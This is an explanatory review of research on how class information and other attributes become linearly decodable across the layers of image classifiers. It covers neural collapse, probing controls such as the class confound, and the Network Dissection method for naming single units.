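Probe error reveals how well a linear classifier can separate the classes, but not how the pictures are arranged. Two layers with no probe errors could have loose clusters or tight ones. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, tracked the clusters with a measure they call separation fuzziness,

*D* = Tr(*S*_w *S*_b⁺),

where *S*_w is the covariance matrix of features within classes, *S*_b is the covariance matrix of the class means and ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse. For each independent direction in which the class means differ, *D* divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, and then adds up the ratios. It ignores spread in directions that do not distinguish the class means.

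He and Su trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. In the trained networks, each layer multiplied *D* by about the same factor *ρ*, so that after *l* layers

*D*ₗ ≈ *ρ*ˡ *D*₀.

For one 20-layer network, *ρ* was 0.818. If *D* starts at 100, it falls to 82 after one layer, 13 after ten and 2 after nineteen, halving about every three and a half layers. Across nine networks, the correlation between the logarithm of *D* and the layer number had an absolute value of at least 0.997.

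This regularity is partly due to selection, because He and Su trained each design with five or seven learning rates and kept the network that followed the law best. They measured *D* only on training pictures, and the law disappeared without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's activations during training. The law was less clear in ResNet18 and did not hold in the language model BERT. In untrained networks, *D* could increase with depth.

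He and Su also suggest that networks following the law generalise better. In one comparison, a network trained in the ordinary way followed the law and reached 23.85% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. Training the network's two halves separately disrupted the law and gave 19.67%. Both networks classified all the training pictures correctly. Accuracy was poor in both cases because the networks trained on only 1,000 pictures, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. The two training procedures could also differ in other ways that affect accuracy.

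Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured neural collapse below the last layer in three networks on five datasets. The spread within classes, relative to the spread between them, fell mostly in the early layers and then levelled off. The angles between class means kept widening throughout the network. This suggests that a network first groups pictures of the same class, then keeps pushing the groups apart.

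He and Su's equal steps can explain some of the early levelling off, because a quantity that falls by a constant factor at each layer makes most of its absolute progress early. If *D* halves at every layer, the first four layers remove 94% of it. The remaining disagreement may be real, since the networks and training settings differed. According to *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, training noise and the strength of the nonlinearity determine whether all layers contribute equally or the shallow or deep ones contribute more.

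Parker and colleagues also classified each training picture by its nearest class mean at every layer, and compared the result with the network's prediction. On simple datasets such as MNIST, the two agreed on every picture well before the end of the network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, they agreed only in the final layers. Unusually, the spread within classes did not clearly fall during training on this dataset.

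That exception may depend on the details of training. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained a similar network with six hidden layers of 4,096 units and found strong collapse on CIFAR-100 too. In the network's last hidden layer, a version of the ratio fell from 48.1 before training to 0.0013 after training. On all four of their datasets, the ratio decreased with depth and with further training.

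For an average CIFAR-100 class, 56% of the units in the last hidden layer did not activate for any training picture of that class. Almost every unit was inactive for some classes but not for others, so the inactive units can be as informative about the class as the active ones.

Theory is beginning to explain the decline from layer to layer, at least in simplified networks. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows that, in networks without nonlinear steps, the number of layers divided by their width controls how quickly the relative spread within classes falls. It is unclear how far this applies to ordinary classifiers. He and Su consider nonlinearity essential to their law because linear transformations leave *D* almost unchanged.

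The same pattern appears in networks that predict numbers instead of classes. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, studied such networks, including ones that predict a person's age from a photograph or a car's speed and steering angle from a driving simulator. In the layers nearest the output, nearly all the variation in the features lay in as many dimensions as there were numbers to predict. A linear readout of these layers was almost as accurate on the training data as the full network. Deep layers seem to concentrate on whatever the network is trained to predict, whether or not it is a class.

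### Do similar classes sit close together?

In a fully collapsed layer, the class means are evenly spaced. Parker and colleagues found that the class means approach this spacing gradually from layer to layer, so similar classes can still be closer together in the middle of the network. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto found that training made the spacing in the last hidden layer much more even, but still not perfectly even.

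Neither result shows that more similar classes are closer together, because both papers average over all pairs of classes. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto did compare individual pairs, but by which units' activations rise and fall together within each class. These distances varied widely, but they largely followed differences in how many units were silent for each class. Testing for a class hierarchy would require comparing the distances between class means with an independent ranking of similarity, such as one based on how closely dog breeds are related.

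Even after perfect collapse on the training set, we can expect a hierarchy on new pictures, because the network is most likely to confuse visually similar classes, and this confusion brings their average positions closer together. Suppose the class points for husky, malamute and bus form an equilateral triangle, and the network puts 20% of new huskies on the malamute point and 20% of new malamutes on the husky point. The average position of new huskies is then a fifth of the way towards the malamute point, and vice versa. The distance between the two averages shrinks by 40%, while each one's distance from the bus point shrinks by only about 8%. This is another reason to measure class geometry on held-out pictures.

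### When the last layer is not the best one to read

Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes the network had learned, from the same kind of pictures. Researchers often want to reuse a network for other classes or pictures, and a middle layer can work better for this than a later one.

Three groups reported conflicting results in 2025 on whether middle layers have better features than the final layer. Skean and colleagues found that they did in language models, but among vision models only in those trained to predict the next part of a picture. Bolya and colleagues found the best features in the middle of vision models trained to match pictures with related pictures or with captions. Uselis and Oh found useful middle layers in ordinary classifiers, particularly when the test data differed from the training data.

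Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (*Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, 2026) trace the conflict to the choice of test pictures. Skean and colleagues' vision tests used ImageNet, which was part of the models' training data. Odonnat and colleagues instead took an 86-million-parameter vision transformer trained on a large version of ImageNet and probed every layer on 11 other datasets. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, represents each patch as a vector, and updates the vectors in a series of blocks.

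On familiar kinds of pictures, such as flowers, the late layers did well. On pictures with added noise or reduced contrast, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and dropped towards the end. The probes were trained and tested on the altered pictures, so the drop came from the features, not from training the probes only on clean pictures. When Odonnat and colleagues continued training the whole network on each dataset, the last layers became the best again.

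This supports their explanation that late layers specialise in the images and classes the network was first trained on. It also fits Hui and colleagues' observation that stronger collapse can make features less useful for a new task. But Odonnat and colleagues did not directly measure how much each dataset differed from the training data. They ranked the datasets by the accuracy the network reached after further training, so a dataset could count as more different just because it was harder.

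*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, covering 15 vision models on 18 datasets. The models come from four families and have 22 million to 7 billion parameters. Only the ViT family was trained to predict class labels. For each model and dataset, the study compared the last block's output with the best location among eight kinds of activations at every layer. The table gives the last block's accuracy for the 307-million-parameter model in each family, with the gain from the best location in brackets. Quickdraw is a collection of simple line drawings.

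| Model | CIFAR-10 | Quickdraw | Average of 18 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.9% (+1.2) | 43.5% (+4.1) | 66.0% (+4.4) |
| DINOv2 | 99.0% (+0.1) | 59.6% (+8.4) | 78.0% (+2.4) |
| DINOv3 | 98.8% (+0.1) | 61.0% (+7.0) | 79.8% (+1.7) |
| AIMv2 | 98.1% (+0.3) | 60.7% (+6.9) | 79.4% (+1.8) |

The gains were larger on datasets where the last block did badly (rank correlation 0.87). A separate test used probes trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested on corrupted ones. As the corruption got worse, the layer where probes did best was closer to the input.

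These numbers are upper limits, because the study chose the best location by its accuracy on the test pictures. Some of the gain must come from selecting, among many probes, one that scored well partly by chance. Depth explains only part of the gain. Choosing the best layer but always reading the block's output captured 32% of the possible gain on average, while reading the activations inside the last layer's feedforward network captured 42%. This small network processes each patch's vector separately and expands it to several times its usual length before compressing it again. The longer vector gives the probe more numbers to combine, so part of the advantage may have nothing to do with what the layer encodes.

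The best single location was most often in the last layer, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that middle layers are better. It supports only the claim that the last block's output is a poor default for unfamiliar pictures.

### Tables instead of pictures

Class information also builds up in networks that classify rows of a table, such as patients' records. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six transformers that do this. Each takes both labelled and unlabelled rows as input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. On 49 two-class datasets, the distance between rows of different classes generally grew with depth, relative to the distance between rows of the same class.

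Balef and colleagues also trained linear probes on one layer and applied them to another. Probes trained on early layers worked better on later layers than probes trained on later layers did on early ones. This would be expected if later layers keep the features of earlier layers and add new ones, because a probe trained on a later layer would rely partly on features that earlier layers lack.

Balef and colleagues applied the model's own decoder, the part that turns the last layer's activations into a prediction, to early layers, and it performed badly. But when they trained a separate copy of the decoder for each layer, the early layers already gave good predictions. Early layers therefore contained decodable class information, but not yet in a form that the original decoder could use. Much of the later computation seems to refine and reformat a prediction that is already available. In a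 small-scale experiment, a model that applied a single layer six times performed almost as well as one with six different layers.

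## Reading out attributes the classifier was never taught

Researchers can train a linear probe to predict any property they have labels for, not just the classes. They have probed for an object's position, size and usual colour, and for the number of fingers in a picture, in networks whose training labels included none of these. Most of the probes did better than chance, but some would have done so even if the layer encoded only the class.

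### Position and size

Reizinger and colleagues followed their identifiability theorem with tests on DisLib, a group of image datasets whose latent factors are known exactly. The datasets include flat shapes (dSprites), solid shapes in a room (Shapes 3D), objects on a robot arm (MPI 3D), cars and toys. They trained two networks, a three-layer network without convolutions and a ResNet18, to predict only the object's category. They then fitted linear readouts of the other factors to the networks' features and to the raw pixels. The table gives the correlation between the true and predicted values for some of the factors.

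| Picture set | Factor | Raw pixels | Three-layer network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Horizontal position | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| dSprites | Size | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Shapes 3D | Size | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| MPI 3D, rendered | Horizontal position | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| MPI 3D, photographed | Vertical position | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| smallNORB (toys) | Elevation | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

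The squared correlation is the share of the variance that the readout explains. For size in Shapes 3D, a readout from the pixels explains 4% of the variance, and one from ResNet18 explains 98%. For vertical position in the photographs of the robot arm, even the readout from ResNet18 explains only about half.

Position and size vary within each category in these sets, so a readout could not predict them from the category alone. The identifiability theorems don't explain the result either, because they guarantee recovery only of factors that affect the label, and a heart's position in the frame does not affect its label.

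Some of the gains over pixels may not come from training, since Alain and Bengio's probes also improved on pixels in an untrained network.

The ventral stream is the part of the primate visual system usually associated with recognising objects. By 2016, neuroscientists had found that an object's position, size and pose, as well as its category, become easier to decode at later stages of the stream. A network trained only to categorise objects showed the same trend, and these properties could be decoded best from its top hidden layer. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of object location representations in the human brain* also reports that object location emerges in categorisation networks much as it does in people.

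*Category-orthogonal object features guide information processing in recurrent neural networks* (2021) extends this to recurrent networks, which process the same picture over several time steps. The networks sorted objects into 20 categories with 81.2% accuracy. Linear readouts of location, scale and orientation improved from one time step to the next, so the networks did not simply filter out these properties while classifying the object.

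A more controlled experiment suggests that the answer depends on the layer. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, rendered pictures of objects from 117 categories against random backgrounds. They trained some networks on pictures in which the objects' positions varied fully, and others on pictures with less variation. All were trained only to predict the object's category. Variation in position could plausibly make a network either ignore position or encode it better.

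Networks trained on varied object positions gave better readouts of position than the others in the middle layers, but worse ones in the last two. The second-to-last layer averages each unit over the whole picture, which blurs position, but all the networks have that step, so it cannot explain the difference. Xie and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training networks only to estimate an object's distance, position or rotation. These networks encoded the object's category better in their middle layers when the training pictures included more categories. The mechanism is still unclear.

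### Human-annotated factors in photographs

For ordinary photographs, Reizinger and colleagues used ImageNet-X, which adds yes-or-no human labels to ImageNet pictures. Each label marks whether a picture differs from the usual in one way, such as being darker or having a different texture. They probed the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For comparison, they probed untrained copies of both networks and a random projection of the pixels to 2,048 numbers.

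The trained networks' features gave above-chance accuracy for most of the factors, including shape and texture. But "darker" and "brighter" were also decodable from the pixels or the untrained networks, so decoding them did not require a trained network. ResNet-50 did slightly better than the transformer, perhaps only because its layer has 2,048 units and the transformer's has 768.

Some factors occurred in fewer than 1% of pictures, so Reizinger and colleagues resampled the data to contain equal numbers of yes and no labels. They repeated this ten times and tested whether the average accuracy differed from 50%. The ten samples were not independent because they came from the same pool of annotated pictures, so the test can make a small advantage look more certain than it is.

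One of the labels they tested was whether a picture's class was among the first 500 or the last 500 in ImageNet's list. The trained networks did well on this too, as expected, because the class determines the label.

### Why any grouping of the classes is decodable

Suppose a layer encodes only the class, so that every picture of class *k* has the same features *μ*ₖ. Suppose also that the *C* class points are in general position, meaning that the *C* − 1 differences *μ*ₖ − *μ*_C between the other classes and the last one are linearly independent, as they are for collapsed class means.

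Now pick any attribute that is fixed by the class. Let *t*ₖ be 1 if class *k* has the attribute and −1 if it doesn't. A linear probe computes *w*·*h* + *b*, so we want weights with *w*·*μ*ₖ + *b* = *t*ₖ for every class. Subtracting the equation for class *C* from each of the others gives

*w*·(*μ*ₖ − *μ*_C) = *t*ₖ − *t*_C, for *k* = 1, …, *C* − 1.

Because the differences are linearly independent, some *w* satisfies all these equations at once, whatever the values on the right. Setting *b* = *t*_C − *w*·*μ*_C then makes the probe correct for class *C* as well, so it is right for every picture.

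The argument does not depend on what the attribute means. If we tossed a coin for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and labeled those that came up heads "blick", a probe could decode "blick" from a collapsed layer with 100% accuracy. The same is true of "usually yellow" or any other attribute fixed by the class. A probe that succeeds on such an attribute may only be looking up the class.

An attribute that varies within a class avoids the problem, because the class doesn't determine it. The results on position are therefore more informative than a probe for "furry" would be. The annotations in ImageNet-X fall in between, since they differ from picture to picture but some may be much more common in certain classes. Reizinger and colleagues split the pictures at random, so the same classes appeared in training and test, and a probe could get part of its accuracy from the class.

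If the attribute doesn't vary within classes, a researcher can leave some classes out of the probe's training and test it on those. In a collapsed layer, this would reduce the probe to guessing. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights has a weight vector of the form *w* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*μ*ⱼ, summed over the training classes, and the *a*ⱼ sum to zero if the offset *b* is free of the penalty. Measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1, all pairs of class points have the same dot product, −1/(*C* − 1). For a left-out class *m*, therefore,

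*w*·*μ*ₘ = −(1/(*C* − 1)) Σⱼ *a*ⱼ = 0.

The probe's output is *b* for every left-out class, whether or not it has the attribute. If a real probe does better than this, the class points can't be evenly spaced, and classes that share the attribute must have something in common in the layer.

### Colours early, parts late

In *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025) built BAGEL, a tool that probes each layer for a list of concepts. They averaged each unit's activation over the image and trained a logistic regression for each concept and layer. They applied it to eight convolutional designs, from AlexNet to ResNeXt101, on five small classification tasks, whose subjects included huskies and wolves, skin lesions, and architectural styles. Colours and textures were most prominent in the earlier layers, and object parts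 in the deeper ones.

*Prune and distill* (2022) found a similar order in VGG-16, a 2014 convolutional network. Information about several simple image features peaked in early layers, while information about the category rose sharply near the end of the network.

The class confound could produce at least part of BAGEL's pattern. Chorna and colleagues report the average predicted probability of each concept within each class. If snow appeared in 70% of husky pictures and 20% of wolf pictures, an ordinary logistic probe on a layer that contained only the class would give every husky picture a 70% probability of snow and every wolf picture a 20% probability. Its class averages would exactly match the true frequencies. Since class information increases with depth, any concept correlated with the class would seem to emerge in the later layers. Object parts are more likely to be correlated with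 the class than colours are.

The concept labels are another weak point. For three of the five tasks, Chorna and colleagues had no human annotations, so they used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to label the concepts in each picture. CLIP may itself infer "pointed ears" from recognising a husky rather than from the ears.

BAGEL also compares the probes' averages with how often the concepts occur in the data, to find biases the network has added. In one network for huskies and wolves, it flagged "forest", "mountain" and "wood". But the probes' training gave equal total weight to pictures with and without a concept. If a concept is present in 10% of pictures and the layer contains no information about it, such a probe gives it a probability of about 50% in every picture. The tool's default threshold is also 50%, so a rare concept could look like the network's own bias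 even when the layer doesn't encode it.

### The usual colour of grey objects

*Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) studies an object's typical color, which is fixed by its class but easy to remove from the picture. Bananas are usually yellow, but a black-and-white photograph of one shows no yellow. If a probe can still decode "yellow", the information must come from something else about the object.

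They collected up to five pictures for each of 708 kinds of object and labelled each kind with its usual colour, one of ten, using existing lists and the Wikidata database. Most of the Wikidata entries were Pokémon, so they kept only 50 Pokémon. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the distribution of brightness in each one, so that a probe could not recognise white objects by brightness alone.

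They then probed five pretrained vision models. Only Swin-V2 learned from class labels. CLIP and SigLIP learned from captions, and DINOv2 and ViT-MAE learned from images alone.

To deal with the class confound, they divided the kinds of object into five groups, trained each probe on four and tested it on the fifth, so a probe tested on bananas had not been trained on any. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right 14% of the time. At the best layer of each model, the probes were right 40% to 44% of the time, with Swin-V2 lowest at 40.2%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 percentage points higher with colour pictures, so most of what a colour probe normally picks up is the visible colour.

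Chen and colleagues also checked that converting pictures to greyscale removed the colour information. They took pairs of pictures in which the same object had its normal colour or an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry, and converted both to greyscale. A probe for the object's colour in the original picture did about as well as guessing the most common answer. Probes for the object's usual colour did much better, on both normal and repainted objects.

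The probes succeeded on kinds of object they had not trained on, so the representations are more than a list of evenly spaced classes. But this doesn't show that the models have a direction for "usually yellow". Related objects often have the same colour, so a probe could give a polar bear the right colour because the bear resembles an arctic fox. Greyscale pictures also retain texture, material and shading, which may be associated with certain colours. Chen and colleagues accept this, and claim only that the colour can be decoded through the representation of the object.

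Another of their measurements fits this explanation. They trained a second probe to identify the object, and checked how often the colour probe predicted the usual colour of whatever object the second probe predicted, right or wrong. In the late layers of four of the models, the two probes agreed about 55% to 65% of the time, which is more often than the colour probe was correct. When the object probe misclassified a picture, the object it predicted was often in the colour probe's training set. The colour probe may have made the same mistake and predicted that object's colour.

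### From two to three

Position and colour are usually visible properties. Number is more abstract, because three fingers, three dots and a handwritten "3" have almost no pixels in common. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested whether 46 vision models encode the step from two to three in the same way across different kinds of picture.

They used four kinds: handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they paired every picture of a two with a picture of a three that had similar final-layer features, and subtracted one feature vector from the other. If the model has a consistent direction for "one more than two", these difference vectors should point the same way. For *n* pairs with differences *Δ*₁, …, *Δ*ₙ, the measure of consistency is

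(1/*n*) Σₖ cos(*Δ*ₖ, *v*₋ₖ),

where *v*₋ₖ is the average of all the differences except *Δ*ₖ. To compare two kinds of picture, they calculated the average difference for one kind and its cosines with the differences for the other. The baseline used randomly chosen pairs.

The differences were more consistent than the baseline within a single kind of picture in all 46 models, but in only 47% of the comparisons across kinds. In a vision transformer trained on class labels, consistency within a kind was between 0.45 and 0.59, but 8 of the 12 comparisons across kinds were no better than the baseline, and the other four were at most 0.05. In CLIP, all 12 beat the baseline, but consistency was still low, between 0.08 and 0.29.

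The result within one kind of picture is therefore weak evidence for a concept of number. For handwritten digits, the direction from "2" to "3" might just be the direction from one shape to another. Like leaving out classes, testing across kinds of picture removes a shortcut that the probe could otherwise use.

Sonthalia and colleagues ran the same test on nine other changes:

| Change | Consistent within one kind of picture | Consistent across kinds |
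|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100% | 99% |
| Young to old | 100% | 95% |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 86% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 52% |
| Two to three | 100% | 47% |
| Dry to wet | 98% | 18% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons, across all models, that beat the baseline. The direction transferred best when the visual evidence stayed the same. For example, a dog has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, but a dirty carpet looks different from a dirty swimming pool. Models with more consistent directions within each kind of picture also tended to have more consistent directions across kinds. In those models, a direction found in one kind of picture worked better as a probe on another.

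These tests used only the final layer. A middle layer of the transformer might have had a more general direction for number, because classifiers can lose information about position in their last layers.

### Controls

Good results from a probe can come from the picture, the network's architecture, its training, or the probe itself. Different controls address these possibilities.

Probing the raw pixels shows whether the network has made a property easier to decode, and probing an untrained copy shows whether training was responsible. Training the probe on shuffled labels shows what accuracy to expect when the labels are unrelated to the pictures. If that probe predicts the shuffled labels of new pictures better than chance, the experiment is flawed. For example, the same picture may appear in both the training and test sets.

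Shuffling the labels of individual pictures does not control for the class confound, however. It breaks the link between attribute and class, so a probe that relied on class would fail on the shuffled labels, and its original success would wrongly look like evidence that the features encode the attribute. Controlling for the confound requires shuffling the labels by class, so that all bananas become "blue" and all strawberries "grey".

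Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control of this kind for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag that it keeps in all sentences. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can do well only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang defined the *selectivity* of a probe as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. (This is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit.)

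They found that popular nonlinear probes of the language model ELMo had low selectivity. The probes predicted parts of speech accurately, but they could also learn many of the random tags. Dropout, a common way of restricting a network during training, did little to increase selectivity, but other restrictions on the probes did increase it.

Even a linear probe has a selectivity of zero in the collapsed layer of the earlier derivation, because it gets 100% on both "usually yellow" and "blick". So a linear probe is not automatically a safe choice, and the control matters most in the last layers of a classifier, where the classes are easiest to separate.

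### Weak and strong probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang's results favour weak probes, because a strong one can learn the task by itself. Weak probes, such as linear ones, also fit the way many networks work, since a classifier's final layer is linear.

Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), treating probing as a way to estimate how much information a representation contains about a property. Any probe gives a lower bound on this amount, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view, deliberately choosing a weaker probe only makes the estimate worse.

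Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be largely because they want to know different things. A strong probe is better for showing that a layer contains information about an attribute, but the network's input always contains at least as much. A weak probe shows whether the information is easy to extract, which Xu and colleagues' "usable information" measures.

Voita and Titov proposed a compromise in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They count the bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A powerful probe is allowed, but its complexity adds to the total. Memorising a random tag for every word therefore takes more bits than learning a simple rule, even if both reach the same accuracy.

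Chen and colleagues found a case where a linear probe missed information that must have been there. Systems that answer questions about pictures often combine a vision model with a language model, then continue training the two together. In two such systems, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, this joint training made both the object and its usual colour harder for a linear probe to decode from the vision model, but both became decodable again inside the language model. The language model receives the picture only through the vision model, and blank pictures gave results close to the baseline, so the vision model's output must still have contained the information.

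The information may have been in a nonlinear form, but a simpler possibility is that some of it was in the differences between patches. The probes used the average over all patches of the picture, whereas the next stage of the system receives the patches separately. A more powerful probe applied to the same average might also have missed this information.

### Properties the task did not require

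Even a well-controlled probe can decode a property that the network did not need for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with networks trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They built training sets in which a property such as the tense of the verb was the same in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still decode the property from the trained networks.

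Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input, which had already been trained on other text. Tense was therefore encoded before the networks began to learn their task, and learning the task did not remove it. In experiments with artificial data, Ravichander and colleagues also found that networks encoded properties well above chance even when those properties were distributed as random noise.

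The results on position look similar. An object's position did not help Xie and colleagues' networks to name its category, but their middle layers encoded position, and did so better when it varied more. This encoding could be a by-product of computing something else, or a necessary step towards recognising objects wherever they appear. Researchers have to alter the activations to find out which.

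Chen and colleagues also found that a probe could decode information missing from a system's answers. They gave greyscale pictures to PaliGemma, another system that combines a vision model with a language model, and asked for the object's typical real-world colour. A probe on the language model's representation of the picture was right 43% of the time. PaliGemma's answers were right only 4% of the time, although it named the object correctly in 61% of cases. The 4% score may partly reflect how PaliGemma phrases its answers, because for Molmo the probe and the answers were about equally accurate, at 43% and 45%.

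## Matching single units to human concepts

A linear probe combines all the units of a layer, so its success does not show whether any single unit tracks the property. Early researchers looked for such units by eye and named each one after what its most activating pictures had in common. This is slow for a layer of several hundred units, and the names depend on the observer. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the observer with a fixed procedure that scores every unit of a convolutional network against a long list of concepts.

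### How Network Dissection names a unit

The procedure needs images labelled with where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most labels outline a region pixel by pixel, while scene and texture labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

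Each unit then goes through six steps:

1. Run all the Broden pictures through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's coarse grid of activations to the size of the picture, interpolating between grid points.
4. Highlight the pixels where the enlarged activation reaches the threshold.
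5. For every concept, compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels that are both highlighted and labelled, divided by the number that are highlighted or labelled or both. Both counts are totals over all pictures that have labels of the concept's category.
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues score a layer by the number of different concepts that its units match, which they call the number of unique detectors. Ten units that match "dog" count as one. Unlike a probe, the procedure involves no training, so it can't learn the concept by itself.

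### How weak a match can be

Suppose a unit might be a lamp detector, and the collection consists of three pictures:

| Picture | Lamp pixels | Highlighted pixels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | 300 | 200 | 150 |
| Office | 500 | 100 | 50 |
| Beach | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 800 | 500 | 200 |

The union is 800 + 500 − 200 = 1,100 pixels, so the IoU is 200/1,100, or about 0.18. The unit easily passes as a lamp detector, although 60% of the pixels it highlights are not lamp pixels and it misses three quarters of the lamp pixels. With only 50 shared pixels, the IoU would be 50/1,250, which is exactly 0.04, and 90% of the highlighted pixels would not be lamp pixels.

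Even so, an IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. A unit that highlighted a random 0.5% of all pixels would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005, no matter how common the concept was.

The fixed threshold also limits how high the score can go, because IoU can't exceed the smaller area divided by the larger one. Every unit highlights roughly 0.5% of the pixels, whatever it detects. If a concept covers 0.05% of them, even a perfect detector scores only about 0.1. If a colour covers 20% of the pixels, no unit can score above 0.025 for it, so none could count as its detector.

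Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off affects the number of detectors but not how the networks rank. The count is therefore more useful for comparing networks than for proving that a particular unit detects lamps. Some matches are much stronger than the cut-off requires. In ResNet-152, a deep convolutional network, the best units for trains and dogs had IoUs of 0.293 and 0.216, respectively.

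### What people thought of the names

To check the names, Bau and colleagues paid online workers to look at 15 pictures per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judge whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from the procedure and others from people who had described the units earlier. The units came from the five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the project, also reports how many units matched each kind of concept.

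| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colours and textures | Objects | Human names accepted | Automatic names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects dominate the last two, much as Zeiler and Fergus had seen by eye. The percentages cover only the units that people could interpret, so the 71% at conv5 excludes 62 units for which people found no valid description.

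The automatic names were worst for textures. At conv5, workers accepted 39% of the automatic texture names, compared with 96% of the human ones. For scenes, they accepted slightly more of the automatic names (86%) than of the human ones (81%).

In some disagreements, the procedure and people gave different names to the same pattern. The procedure labelled one unit "sky" where people wrote "blue", another "food" where people wrote "orange", and a third "chequered" where people wrote "windows". The two properties in each pair often occur together in photographs, like furriness and the absence of wheels in the four-class example. The procedure can also assign only labels in Broden, so a unit that perfectly detects something missing from Broden gets a poor score.

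### How training changes the units

Bau and colleagues also found that the last convolutional layer matched more concepts in networks trained to recognise scenes than in networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's objects. They suggest this is because a scene consists of many objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise the scene.

ResNet-152 matched the most concepts and AlexNet the fewest. This comparison favours wide layers, since ResNet-152 has 2,048 units in its last convolutional layer and AlexNet has 256. VGG-16 matched the most concepts per unit. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units raised the number of concepts it matched with almost no change in accuracy, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more.

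Self-supervised networks learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as reassembling a cut-up picture or predicting a video's sound. Those in the comparison had many texture units but few object units. A network that learned to colour greyscale photographs had almost no colour units, as expected, since its input had no colour. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network to write captions, and it developed many object units. Captions mention objects, so this supports the view that units come to match concepts the task requires.

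Zhou and colleagues also tracked units while retraining an ImageNet network to recognise scenes. Of the 256 units at conv5, 139 kept the same label. Among the 117 that changed, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with similar colours. One unit's label changed from white dogs to waterfalls, and its best labels in between were "white" and "crystalline", so it may have been responding all along to something simpler than a dog.

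### An aeroplane unit without an aeroplane label

Bau and colleagues modified the procedure in their 2020 study of a VGG-16 trained on 365 types of scene. They used a segmentation network instead of people to mark the concepts, expanded the list to 1,825 concepts, and highlighted the top 1% of each unit's activations instead of the top 0.5%. The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Units two layers earlier matched fewer kinds of object (28) but more parts (25).

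One of the objects was the aeroplane, which was not among the training labels. Unit 150 had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes in pictures of scenes. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet pictures, which the network had not been trained on. They predicted "aeroplane" whenever the unit's highest activation in a picture exceeded 23.4, and this separated the classes "airliner" and "warplane" from all the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on aeroplanes and on everything else, so guessing gives 50%.

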